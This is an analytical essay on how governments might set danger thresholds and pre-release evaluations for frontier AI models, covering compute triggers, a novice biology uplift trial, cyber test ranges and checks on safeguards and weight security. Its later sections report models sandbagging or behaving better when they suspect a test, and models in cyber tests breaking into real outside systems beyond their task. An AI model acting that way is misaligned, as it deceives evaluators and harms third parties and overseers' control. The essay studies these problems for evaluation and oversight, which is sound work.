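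Comparing a model with what is already available is still reasonable in some cases. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends only lighter measures for downloadable models well behind the frontier. The EU Code uses a comparison with currently available models in one place. It does not require companies to protect a model against theft if anyone can download a more capable one, which is reasonable because a thief would gain nothing.

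But a company can quickly withdraw a model it runs on its own computers, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out. A developer might justify releasing a downloadable model by comparing it with a rival's hosted one. If the rival then withdraws its model or improves its filters, the comparison no longer justifies the release, but people still have the copies they downloaded.

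A drafter can use both comparisons for different purposes. The threshold should use a fixed baseline, such as the tools people had in a named year before capable AI models were widely available. Officials can consider current alternatives when they decide about release. A model that gives gangs a 6% chance would then still count as dangerous even if similar models were already available, but officials might conclude that holding it back would achieve little. With a fixed baseline, more and more models will cross the threshold as AI improves, so the government will eventually need higher levels to identify the most dangerous ones.

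### A laboratory trial with novices

The largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory shows how hard uplift is to measure. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people in the Boston area with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The models, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, had their filters for blocking dangerous biology requests switched off.

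For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a virus that is not known to cause disease. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

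That interval is very wide. The success rate without AI was 6.6%, so the interval is compatible with AI cutting the rate to under 2% or raising it to about 17%. The trial is some evidence against a tripling, but it doesn't rule out a doubling. If a threshold defined a model as dangerous when it added ten percentage points, this trial would not show whether the models had crossed it.

The researchers planned the trial expecting about 19% of participants to finish without AI and 40% with it. Hong and colleagues calculate that, because far fewer finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

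Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. People with AI also got further in 21 of the 22 tracked steps. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no effect, and an unplanned analysis is weaker evidence than the main result.

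The trial gives drafters good reason to distrust written tests. Models of the time outperformed experts on biology benchmarks, yet they did not make many novices competent at laboratory work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, and the models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials. A threshold based on a benchmark score might therefore have overstated the danger of novices using these models.

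A threshold should also specify what a trial has to rule out. If a model counts as safe whenever testers find no significant uplift, almost any model will pass a small trial, and developers have a reason to keep trials small. A better rule would clear a model only if the trial was large enough to rule out an increase above the limit. With success rates this low, evaluators would have to recruit many more people or score earlier stages of the work.

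The results don't show how much a determined attacker could achieve. Participants were given the materials and equipment, which made the work easier than in real life, but they had only eight weeks and could not study outside their sessions. Hong and colleagues warn against using their estimate as a worst case.

The trial tested models from mid-2025, with two newer ones added in its last weeks. Developers have since released much stronger models, and the trial can't show that these give novices as little help. The results for the people without AI should stay useful for longer. A government that repeated the same tasks with similar recruits could use that group's 6.6% as a rough fixed baseline, although it would still need a new control group to check that its recruits were no more skilled than the trial's.

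## Deciding which models must be submitted

A laboratory trial that takes 153 volunteers and eight weeks is worth running on only a few models, so a government needs an easier test, or trigger, for picking them. California's SB 53 describes what makes a good trigger. Each year, a state department must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, and it should aim for definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify (*California SB 53*, 2025, in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws). Bommasani and colleagues compare triggers on nearly the same criteria. None of these criteria concerns danger, and the triggers that satisfy them best are often poor at picking out dangerous models.

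### Training compute

The usual threshold in US law is 10^26 operations. When President Biden's order introduced it in 2023, the most capable models had taken 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer to train, according to *Legal Considerations*. The figure marked the next step beyond existing models, and nobody had found that models became dangerous at that level. The first model known to cross it was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, according to *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI models.

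The order is no longer in force, but California, New York and Illinois use its figure in their laws, and so does a draft federal bill, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. The center, a think tank, sees "no strong technical basis" for any of these definitions. The EU AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. That is low enough to include GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train.

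A developer can work out roughly where a planned model will fall. For large language models of the common "dense" type, which use all their parameters on every piece of text, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are words or pieces of words. Training a model with 300 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes 6 × (3 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 5.4 × 10^25 operations, which is more than five times the EU threshold and about half the US one.

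The developer can check the result against its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the top speed of each chip, the share of that speed they achieve, and the training time. For example, 50,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that speed, would finish training this model in about 31 days.

The developer will probably then fine-tune the model on selected examples and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. If these stages take another 5 × 10^25 operations, the total is 1.04 × 10^26, just above the US threshold. Whether the model has crossed the threshold depends on which operations the law counts.

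| Computation | 2023 US order | California's SB 53 | EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Not specified | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private training data with a model | Not specified | Not specified | Counts, even for discarded data |
| Training a larger model whose outputs a smaller one learns from | Not specified | Not specified | Does not count |
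| Safety tests | Not specified | Not specified | Does not count |
| Answering users after release | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count |

The example model therefore exceeds California's threshold. The 2023 order referred only to the computing power a model "was trained using", so a developer could have argued that its threshold applied only to the first stage.

Developers can usually tell before training whether a model will cross a compute threshold, and both California and the EU rely on this. California's SB 53 applies once a developer has started training a model that it intends to take past the threshold. Article 52 of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the threshold. But a developer may decide on more reinforcement learning only after seeing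 how the model performs, so under the Commission's guidelines, developers below the threshold should also keep counting the compute they use.

Estimates near a threshold are unreliable for deciding whether a model is above or below it. The Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. With that margin, the true figure for the example model could be between about 7.3 × 10^25 and 1.35 × 10^26. SB 53 sets no margin. A drafter could avoid disputes by requiring notice from any developer whose estimate is within 30% of the threshold.

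Outsiders have a harder time determining how much compute a model used. Where a company publishes no training details, Epoch AI infers compute from the model's benchmark scores, and its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, a range that includes the US threshold. The company that runs the data centre would know more. Bommasani and colleagues warn that when companies alone decide whether a rule applies to them, many may decide that it doesn't, as happened under an earlier AI rule in New York. A compute trigger therefore needs to come with some right to inspect records.

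### How many models cross the lines

In May 2025, Epoch AI projected that about 10 models would have been trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026, 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure could be as low as 61 if investment stalls, or as high as 528 if it booms. On the middle projection, about 78 models a year would cross the threshold between 2028 and 2030. CAISI had completed little more than 40 evaluations in total by May 2026. Raising the threshold to 10^27 would delay the problem by about a year, and Epoch AI still expects more than 100 models above that level by 2030.

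These projections include only notable models, such as those that set records or attract many users, and count each large training run once. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, for example, count as one model because R1 is a further-trained version of V3. A government that required developers to submit each substantially changed version would receive more submissions.

More models cross the EU line of 10^25 FLOP of training compute. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above it and another 22 that it could not rule out. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from GovAI, forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028.

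### What compute misses

The same ability takes less compute each year because developers find better training methods. Epoch AI cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year. If training a model to a certain level of hacking skill took 10^26 operations at the end of 2024, it would take between 3.6 × 10^24 and 3.1 × 10^25 two years later. That model would be below the US line at either rate, and below the EU line too at the faster rate. A fixed line can therefore miss dangerous models while also covering too many models overall.

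Distillation is a quicker way to stay under the threshold. A developer trains a small model on a larger model's outputs, which gives it much of the larger model's ability. Suppose the 300-billion-parameter model writes 10 trillion tokens of private training text. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so this uses 6 × 10^24 operations. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on that text takes another 1.8 × 10^24. By the EU's method, the small model's total is 7.8 × 10^24, just under the threshold, because the 5.4 × 10^25 operations used to train the larger model don't count. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, but legislators removed that provision in March 2026 when they adopted California's language. A rule that counted the larger model's compute would close this loophole, but it would also cover many small models that run on phones and endanger nobody.

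California and the EU include reinforcement learning in their compute totals, but a total doesn't show what the developer used the compute for. Using 10^25 operations to have a model practise software attacks may raise its hacking skill much more than using the same number to train it on general text.

None of the thresholds counts computation at the time of use. Many recent models give better answers when they work longer on each question, so a model below a threshold may outperform one above it if a user pays for more computing time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that reinforcement learning and computation at the time of use have both become more important relative to pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of text. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes reports that companies no longer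 saw enough return from larger pre-training runs, but argues that the race to scale them up isn't over. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations.

### Compute as a first screen

In 2024, when California was considering SB 1047, people argued about using a compute threshold to decide which models the bill should cover. Sara Hooker, who then led the research division of the AI company Cohere, found "no clear scientific support" for using compute as a proxy for risk, according to SecurityWeek's *How Do You Know When AI is Powerful Enough to be Dangerous?*. The investor Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if curing cancer took a model trained with 10^26 operations. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill, accepted that the threshold was imperfect but called compute "sort of the best thing we have". Scott Wiener,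 the state senator behind the bill, argued that the threshold left out models already tested and found unable to cause critical harm.

Horowitz's objection is a good argument against banning large models but a weak one against testing them, since a few weeks of testing would not prevent a cure for cancer. Wiener's argument was reasonable in 2024, when no public model had crossed the threshold. It is weaker now because a new model below the threshold can be far more capable than the models people had tested then.

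Hooker's objection is the most serious for a trigger, because a dangerous model below the threshold never reaches the next check. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute may work best as a cheap initial filter and that governments should not use it alone. That seems right, because no other trigger lets a developer know so clearly and so early whether it must submit a model. But governments also need a second trigger to catch the dangerous models that a compute threshold misses.

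### Standing relative to the best models

The White House commitments of 2023 covered models more powerful than the current frontier, which left out a model that only equalled the leader. Newer definitions include such models, as well as some that trail the leader. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems whose performance on a broad set of benchmarks is at most a year behind the best. The Frontier Model Forum's definition covers any general-purpose model that outperforms all models in wide use for at least 12 months, on either ordinary benchmarks or tests of high-risk abilities.

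The lag also makes the trigger more predictable. A developer planning a launch in June 2027 needs to compare its model with the best model of June 2026, which is already on the market when much of the work begins. The developer can't know its own model's score before training, but it can forecast the score from smaller models.

A developer could avoid a relative trigger by choosing benchmarks on which its model does badly, so the government would have to name the benchmarks. Brundage and colleagues expect that such a trigger would cover very few systems if progress on benchmarks slowed, and many if there were a sudden advance.

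The larger problem with a relative trigger is that abilities that are dangerous one year are still dangerous later. If the best models of 2026 can guide a novice through a serious attack, a company that reaches the same level in 2028 could escape testing, even though its safeguards may be weaker than the leaders'. A relative trigger suits a government that mainly wants early warning of new abilities, but one that wants to stop dangerous releases needs a fixed trigger as well.

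*Legal Considerations* describes another way to identify unfamiliar models. US law requires a manufacturer to get permission before making a chemical that isn't on the Environmental Protection Agency's list of known substances. A similar list for AI would let models drop out of the frontier category once officials understood them. Someone would have to decide how different a model must be to count as new, which is harder for models than for chemicals.

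### Scores on tests

A government could require submission of any model that does well enough on a short test, such as a set of automated hacking tasks. Such a test measures danger more directly than compute does, and it would catch a distilled model. The US order of June 2026 uses a cyber threshold of this kind, but it is classified.

The developer can't know the test result before training, but it could test partly trained versions, which would give some weeks of notice. The EU already accepts forecasts of benchmark scores as evidence when a developer disputes its model's classification.

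A test score is easier to manipulate than compute. A developer can lower the score by giving the model poor instructions, leaving out useful tools, or testing it before the last stage of training. Measurement is also less settled than in other fields. Bommasani and colleagues compare test-based triggers with the US limit on lead in children's products, 100 parts per million. Laboratories can check lead content, but they have no agreed method for measuring how much a model would help someone break into a network. Each danger also needs its own test, since a hacking test doesn't measure biological risks, and there will be no test for a danger that nobody expects.

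### The developer's size and spending

A company knows its revenue before it trains a model, and auditors can verify the figure. SB 53 applies its full requirements only to developers with revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. That total includes affiliates' revenue, so a company can't fall below the threshold by moving its AI work to a small subsidiary.

Revenue measures whether a company can afford to comply, but has little to do with what its models can do. A new laboratory with $5 billion from investors and almost no sales would fall below the revenue threshold. A company whose sales rose sharply in the year it released a dangerous model would also fall below it, because only the previous year's revenue counts.

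Bommasani and colleagues advise against using general measures of company size. They point to DeepSeek, a small Chinese company with a very influential model, and note that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI could also look small by number of employees. A size trigger could also cover a huge manufacturer that is only trying out AI. Training cost, which the final version of SB 1047 used, is more closely tied to the model, but it depends on the price the developer assumes for computing time and falls as chips improve.

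### Number of users

More people can misuse a popular model, and its failures affect more people. Annex XIII of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, takes this into account by presuming that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. It also lists the number of registered end users as a factor for officials to consider.

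A threshold based on the number of users comes too late to trigger testing before a new product's release, because the product has no users yet. It works better when a company replaces the model inside a popular chatbot, since the company knows how many people will get the new model on the first day. A company could keep its user count down by not requiring registration or by splitting a service into several products. The threshold also misses the kind of danger this testing is for, because a biological attack needs only one user. It is probably most useful for deciding when to evaluate a model again after release.

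### Decisions by officials

Fixed rules will always misclassify some models, and the AI Act lets officials correct this in both directions. The European Commission can designate a general-purpose model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It can consider benchmark scores, the tools a model has access to, the number of users and several other criteria. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

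A developer whose model was trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations can try to show that it doesn't belong in the EU's systemic-risk category. The developer must supply the evidence, and its obligations continue while the European Commission decides. Under the Commission's guidelines, safeguards are not a valid reason for exemption, because a model with filters still has the underlying ability. The developer can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, whose level the Commission expects to rise over time. But a model can be far from the best and still help someone make a weapon, so an exemption from danger testing should depend on evidence about the dangerous ability.

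Designation can catch a model that every numerical rule misses, but developers can't predict which models will be designated. Officials can also only designate models they know about, so a company that quietly trains an unusual model will avoid designation until it announces the launch. Designation therefore works best alongside a simple requirement to register large or specialised training runs. The criteria should be public, because officials may hesitate to designate models from popular companies or be too quick to designate models from unpopular ones.

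### Narrow and open-weight models

Most of these triggers miss models built for one purpose. SB 53 covers only models with broad training data and general uses. The EU guidelines exclude models that do only one kind of task, such as playing chess or modelling the weather, even if training them took 10^24 operations. The same reasoning would exclude a model that only designs viruses. Annex XIII lists biological sequences among the types of input and output to consider, but the Commission can designate only general-purpose models.

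The 2023 US order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of genetic data would take 1.2 × 10^23 operations, which is above that threshold but less than 1/800 of the general one. No biology model was near the general threshold in 2025. Epoch AI searched for biology models above 10^25 operations and found none. A developer could have avoided the lower threshold by mixing in enough ordinary text to make the genetic data a minority. A threshold based on the amount of compute spent on biological data would be harder to avoid. It would still cover many models for designing medicines, so the first review should be quick.

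Testing before release matters more for open-weight models, which anyone can download, because the developer can't take them back. The EU guidelines exempt some open-source models from documentation duties, but not those with systemic risk. A relative trigger with a one-year lag would include open-weight models only while they stay within a year of the leading models. A trigger based on the number of users would work badly for them because nobody can count the people running their own copies.

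Open weights also complicate who must submit a model. Suppose one company publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, and another downloads it and trains it with 2 × 10^25 more. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 exceeds California's threshold. SB 53 counts both the original run and later changes when it defines a frontier model. But it defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power, and neither company has done so alone. A drafter should state that whoever takes a model over the threshold must submit it.

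### Combining triggers

A rule that joins two triggers with "or" covers more models than one that joins them with "and". The table applies four rules to four invented models. The first is the 1.04 × 10^26 model from the earlier calculation, built by a laboratory with $200 million in revenue. The second is the distilled model at 7.8 × 10^24, built by a large company and as good as last year's best. The third is the genetics model at 1.2 × 10^23. The fourth is a large company's general model at 2 × 10^25, two years behind the leaders.

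| Model | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 and revenue over $500 million | Over 10^26 or within a year of the best | Same as previous column, or over 10^23 on biological data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small laboratory's large model | Submit | Escapes | Submit | Submit |
| Distilled model | Escapes | Escapes | Submit | Submit |
| Genetics model | Escapes | Escapes | Escapes | Submit |
| General model, two years behind | Escapes | Escapes | Escapes | Escapes |

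The revenue condition excludes a small company's model even if it may be as dangerous as a large company's. SB 53 uses the condition more sensibly than the table suggests. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a developer that exceeds only the compute threshold must still publish a basic report, while one that exceeds both thresholds must publish a full safety framework. Reducing a small company's paperwork is reasonable. Exempting its models from testing would be harder to defend, and the government could pay for the tests instead.

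The last column covers every model in the table except the one two years behind. The EU's lower threshold would cover that model too, unless its developer persuaded the Commission otherwise. Whether leaving it out is safe depends on what models could do two years earlier. If the leading models were already dangerous then, the rule needs another criterion for inclusion, such as a minimum score on a hacking or biology test. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar approach for specialised models, with one threshold for general ability and others for particular risks. Meeting any one of them would be enough.

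Each additional trigger adds to the evaluators' work, but they can limit that work by testing in two steps. Every model that meets any of the triggers would take a short automated test, and only those with worrying results would go on to longer trials with experts and volunteers. If 78 models a year met the triggers and the short test cleared three-quarters of them, about 20 would need the longer trials. The government should run the short test itself, since a developer wanting to avoid the longer trials could get a low score by testing carelessly. It should also set the cutoff low enough that borderline models go on to the longer trials.

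## What evaluators must check before release

Once a model meets a trigger for evaluation, evaluators have to find out whether it crosses a danger threshold and whether the developer can keep its abilities from people who would misuse them. The table lists nine checks in the order evaluators carry them out, because a good result on a later check means little if an earlier one failed. For example, a test of hacking skill is no use if the developer sent an older version of the model.

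| Check | Evidence that is good enough | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| The tested version is the one for release | The two sets of weights match exactly | The developer trained the model further after the tests |
| Testers have a version without safeguards | The model attempts every dangerous task | The records contain refusals |
| Testers made enough effort | More time, tools and attempts no longer raise the score | The score is still rising when the budget runs out |
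| Dangerous capabilities | Enough attempts to rule out a success rate above the threshold | The model succeeds, or there were too few attempts to tell |
| Strength of safeguards | Skilled people fail to get around them within a fixed number of hours | One method unlocks many dangerous answers |
| Tendency to deceive or exceed instructions | Good behaviour over many realistic tasks, whether or not the model suspects a test | The model acts outside its task, or behaves better when it suspects a test |
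| Security of the weights | An outside team tries to steal them and fails | The team gets in, or the company can't say who has access |
| Use inside the company | Monitors catch bad actions that testers plant | Planted actions go unnoticed |
| Changes after the test | The company reports each change, and a short test shows no rise | The score rises, or the company made a change without reporting it |

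### What CAISI and UK AISI disclose

CAISI has voluntary agreements with five companies. It renegotiated the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Any of the five can withdraw at any time, as The Next Web points out.

According to NIST, the agreements allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. This probably helps most with weapons, where the facts needed to check a model's answer may be secret. CAISI had completed at least 40 evaluations by May 2026, or about two a month since the first agreements. But NIST's announcement doesn't name the models, describe the tests or give any results, so outsiders can't tell from it how thorough the evaluations were or what score would have worried the testers.

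UK AISI publishes more about its tests. It reports that in its first two years it studied more than 30 advanced systems, in areas including cyberattacks, chemistry and biology. Its cyber tests include 95 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. It also uses "ranges", simulated computer networks in which a model has to carry out an attack from start to finish. It reports how many times it ran each model on these ranges and how much text the model could process in each run, so readers can judge how much a result proves.

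### The right model, without its safeguards

Developers often keep training a model until shortly before launch, so evaluators may receive a different version from the one customers get. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, UK AISI's 32-step simulation of an attack on a small company, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version with the same name succeeded in 6 of 10. The newer version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done.

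A company can prove that two versions of a model have identical weights with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file that holds the weights. Changing even one weight changes the code. Evaluators can record the code of the model they test and compare it with the code of the released model, without keeping a copy of the weights. Somebody independent has to calculate the code both times, because otherwise the company could report the first code again. The company also has to list the tools, instructions and filters that it will release with the model, since the code covers only the weights.

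Evaluators need a version of the system without safeguards as well as the release version. Separate filters are simple to switch off, but the model may still refuse some requests because the developer trained it to. A model that refuses a task may still be able to do it, so evaluators can count each remaining refusal as a success at the task, as OpenAI did in one of its biology tests of GPT-6 Astra. This may overstate the model's ability, but overstating it is safer than understating it when the aim is to rule out danger.

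### Enough effort

A model that fails at a task in an hour may succeed in a day. UK AISI therefore plotted how many of the 32 steps in The Last Ones each model completed against the tokens it had used, up to 100 million per run. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16. A curve that flattens well before the limit suggests that more tokens wouldn't help much. If the curve is still climbing at the limit, evaluators should either extend the test or report the score as a minimum.

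Besides allowing enough time to elicit the model's abilities, evaluators should ask the developer for its best score on a similar task. If the developer's staff got much better results, they probably knew of instructions or tools that the evaluators lacked. Briefly training the model on related tasks is another useful check, particularly if the developer plans to let customers train it further.

### The December 2026 cyber test

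UK AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. It worked with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Earlier ranges contained a weakness that the builders had planted for models to find. Zero Energy imitates a company network that follows many standard security practices, and its builders deliberately left no way in. They wanted to test whether a model could find one by itself.

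GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per successful run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behavior the institute had not seen in its ranges before. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that it had expected this range to hold for a lot longer.

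A deadline can greatly affect a result. If UK AISI had stopped every run after 24 hours, at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successes would have counted as failures.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that its results don't show what an ordinary customer could do, because the institute tested both models with their cyber safeguards off. No defenders were trying to stop the attack. An error in the setup also gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended, which may have made the task easier. The test is strong evidence that these models can break into a reasonably secure network that nobody is watching, but weaker evidence that they could break into a bank with a security team on duty all night.

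Tests of another design can show whether a result depends on one artificial network. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports the security company Irregular's tests of the model on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult group, "Elite". These results also point to a large improvement, but a stronger model could still score higher on these challenges. Zero Energy no longer has room for a higher score, at least for the success rate. The difficulty labels need some caution, since both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones.

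### How many runs are enough

A model that fails every run may still be able to succeed. Suppose it succeeds with probability *p* in each run, and that one run doesn't affect another. The chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest success rate still compatible with those failures at 95% confidence is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

For 30 runs, *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30), which is about 9.5%. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer unless there are very few runs.

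| Runs, all failures | Highest success rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 did not complete The Last Ones in any of UK AISI's 10 runs, so on that evidence alone its true success rate could have been as high as 26%. It was probably lower, because the model got only halfway on average. Evaluators should therefore record partial progress.

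Even a 1% success rate can be dangerous if attempts are cheap. At $168 each, 100 attempts would cost about $17,000 and give a 63% chance of at least one success. The low price also helps testers, since 300 runs would cost about $50,000, or half a percent of CAISI's $10 million annual budget. Biology trials with human volunteers are far more expensive to repeat, so governments will often have to accept more uncertainty there.

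Showing that a model is dangerous takes far fewer runs. By the same calculation, 12 successes in 12 runs mean that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on Zero Energy is at least about 78%. Comparing two models takes more runs. The newer version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 runs and the earlier version in 3 of 10, but a difference at least that large would appear about 37% of the time between two equally capable models.

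None of these figures accounts for poor elicitation. If the testers gave the model the wrong tools, 300 failures show only that it rarely succeeds with those tools.

### Whether the safeguards hold

Once evaluators know that a model has a dangerous ability, they need to test whether people can use it in the release version. UK AISI treats this as a separate task. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI assessed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 alongside the cyber tests.

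The testers should be skilled at getting around safeguards, and the report should state how many there were and how many hours they had, because "nobody succeeded" means little if two people tried for an afternoon. A percentage can also mislead. If a filter stops 99% of dangerous requests, someone who tries 50 independent wordings still has about a 39% chance of getting one through. A company can lower that chance by closing the account after a few blocked requests, so evaluators should test how the company responds to repeated attempts as well as the filter.

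A safeguard can also be missing from part of a product. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests, had a gap that the company had not noticed for eleven months. It then raised its past estimate of the risk from chemical and biological weapons of known kinds, according to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Expert testers might never find a gap like this if they use only the main website. Evaluators can check for gaps more cheaply by taking a harmless request that the classifiers are set to block and sending it through every app, programming interface and business partner, then repeating this regularly after release.

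### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when its inputs suggest it is being tested. It might follow its instructions more carefully than usual, or do badly on purpose at a dangerous task, which researchers call sandbagging. Either would make the model look safer than it is.

Suppose a model deceives its user in 5% of the tasks it classifies as real work, but never in those it classifies as likely tests. If it classifies 80% of the evaluators' tasks as likely tests, they will see deception in only 1% of their tasks (0.2 × 5%). They would have a 74% chance of seeing none in 30 tasks. Running more of the same tasks would estimate the 1% more precisely, but customers would still face deception in close to 5% of their tasks.

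Anthropic accepts that this problem affects its own assessments. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that its models may be aware of tests more often, and may be better at acting covertly, than the company believes. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. According to a summary by PulseAugur, METR was concerned that the model's awareness of tests might have weakened the alignment assessment.

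Evaluators can make tests harder to recognise by building tasks from records of real work. They can also search the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, and compare its behaviour in those runs with its behaviour in the others. To check for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, they can train it briefly on similar tasks. If its score then rises far more than so little training could explain, the model probably already had the ability. But a model can suspect a test without saying so in its written reasoning, so a clean result should count for less when the tasks were obviously artificial.

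### Keeping the test contained

A model that believes it is in a simulation may also behave worse, because it thinks nothing it does is real. In 2026, this belief contributed to several incidents in which models broke into real systems during tests.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such cases. An outside company had built the tests. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected it to the open internet, and Claude got into other organisations' computer systems. Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but found no attempt to hide what they had done. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to two problems in the models, motivated reasoning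 and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

On 4 August, UK AISI reported that it had run one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and that in 10 of those runs a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Investigators counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Testers had given the models internet access on purpose. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), this was the institute's standard practice in cyber tests at the time, but the institute has since ended it.

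Mythos 5 went beyond its task in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%. An evaluator who ran it only ten times would have had about a 10% chance of missing this behavior. The test was meant to measure skill, but its records were also some of the best evidence about the model's tendencies. Evaluators should therefore read the records of every capability test for signs of both.

The July break-in at Hugging Face also began in a cyber test, which OpenAI was running on supposedly isolated agents. METR investigated and found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. Evaluators should keep the scoring rules and answers where a model can't reach them even if it escapes from the test.

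Before each test, evaluators should try to reach an outside address from inside the test environment and confirm that they can't, because telling a model that it has no internet access does not contain it. They also need an alarm for any outgoing connection and someone on duty who can stop the run. A model without internet access may score lower than it would in the hands of real attackers, who can look things up. Evaluators can make up for some of the difference by giving the model a stored copy of useful public pages.

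Searching the records afterwards is a poor substitute. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of test runs and found three break-ins. It missed a group of records containing a fourth, from January, and noticed them only about seven months later, in August, while preparing material for an outside review by METR. The company then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and the company found no other cases as serious.

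### The weights and use inside the company

If officials consider a model safe to release only because of its safeguards, that judgement depends on how well the company protects the weights, because anyone who steals them can remove the safeguards. Evaluators should ask who can copy the weights, how quickly anyone would notice, and whether the protections also stop an employee with legitimate access. They can't learn this from a written policy, but they can from an outside team with permission to attempt a theft, provided that the company doesn't choose which methods the team may try. If the weights will be downloadable, neither this check nor the check on safeguards matters after release, so officials have to base their decision on what the model can do without safeguards.

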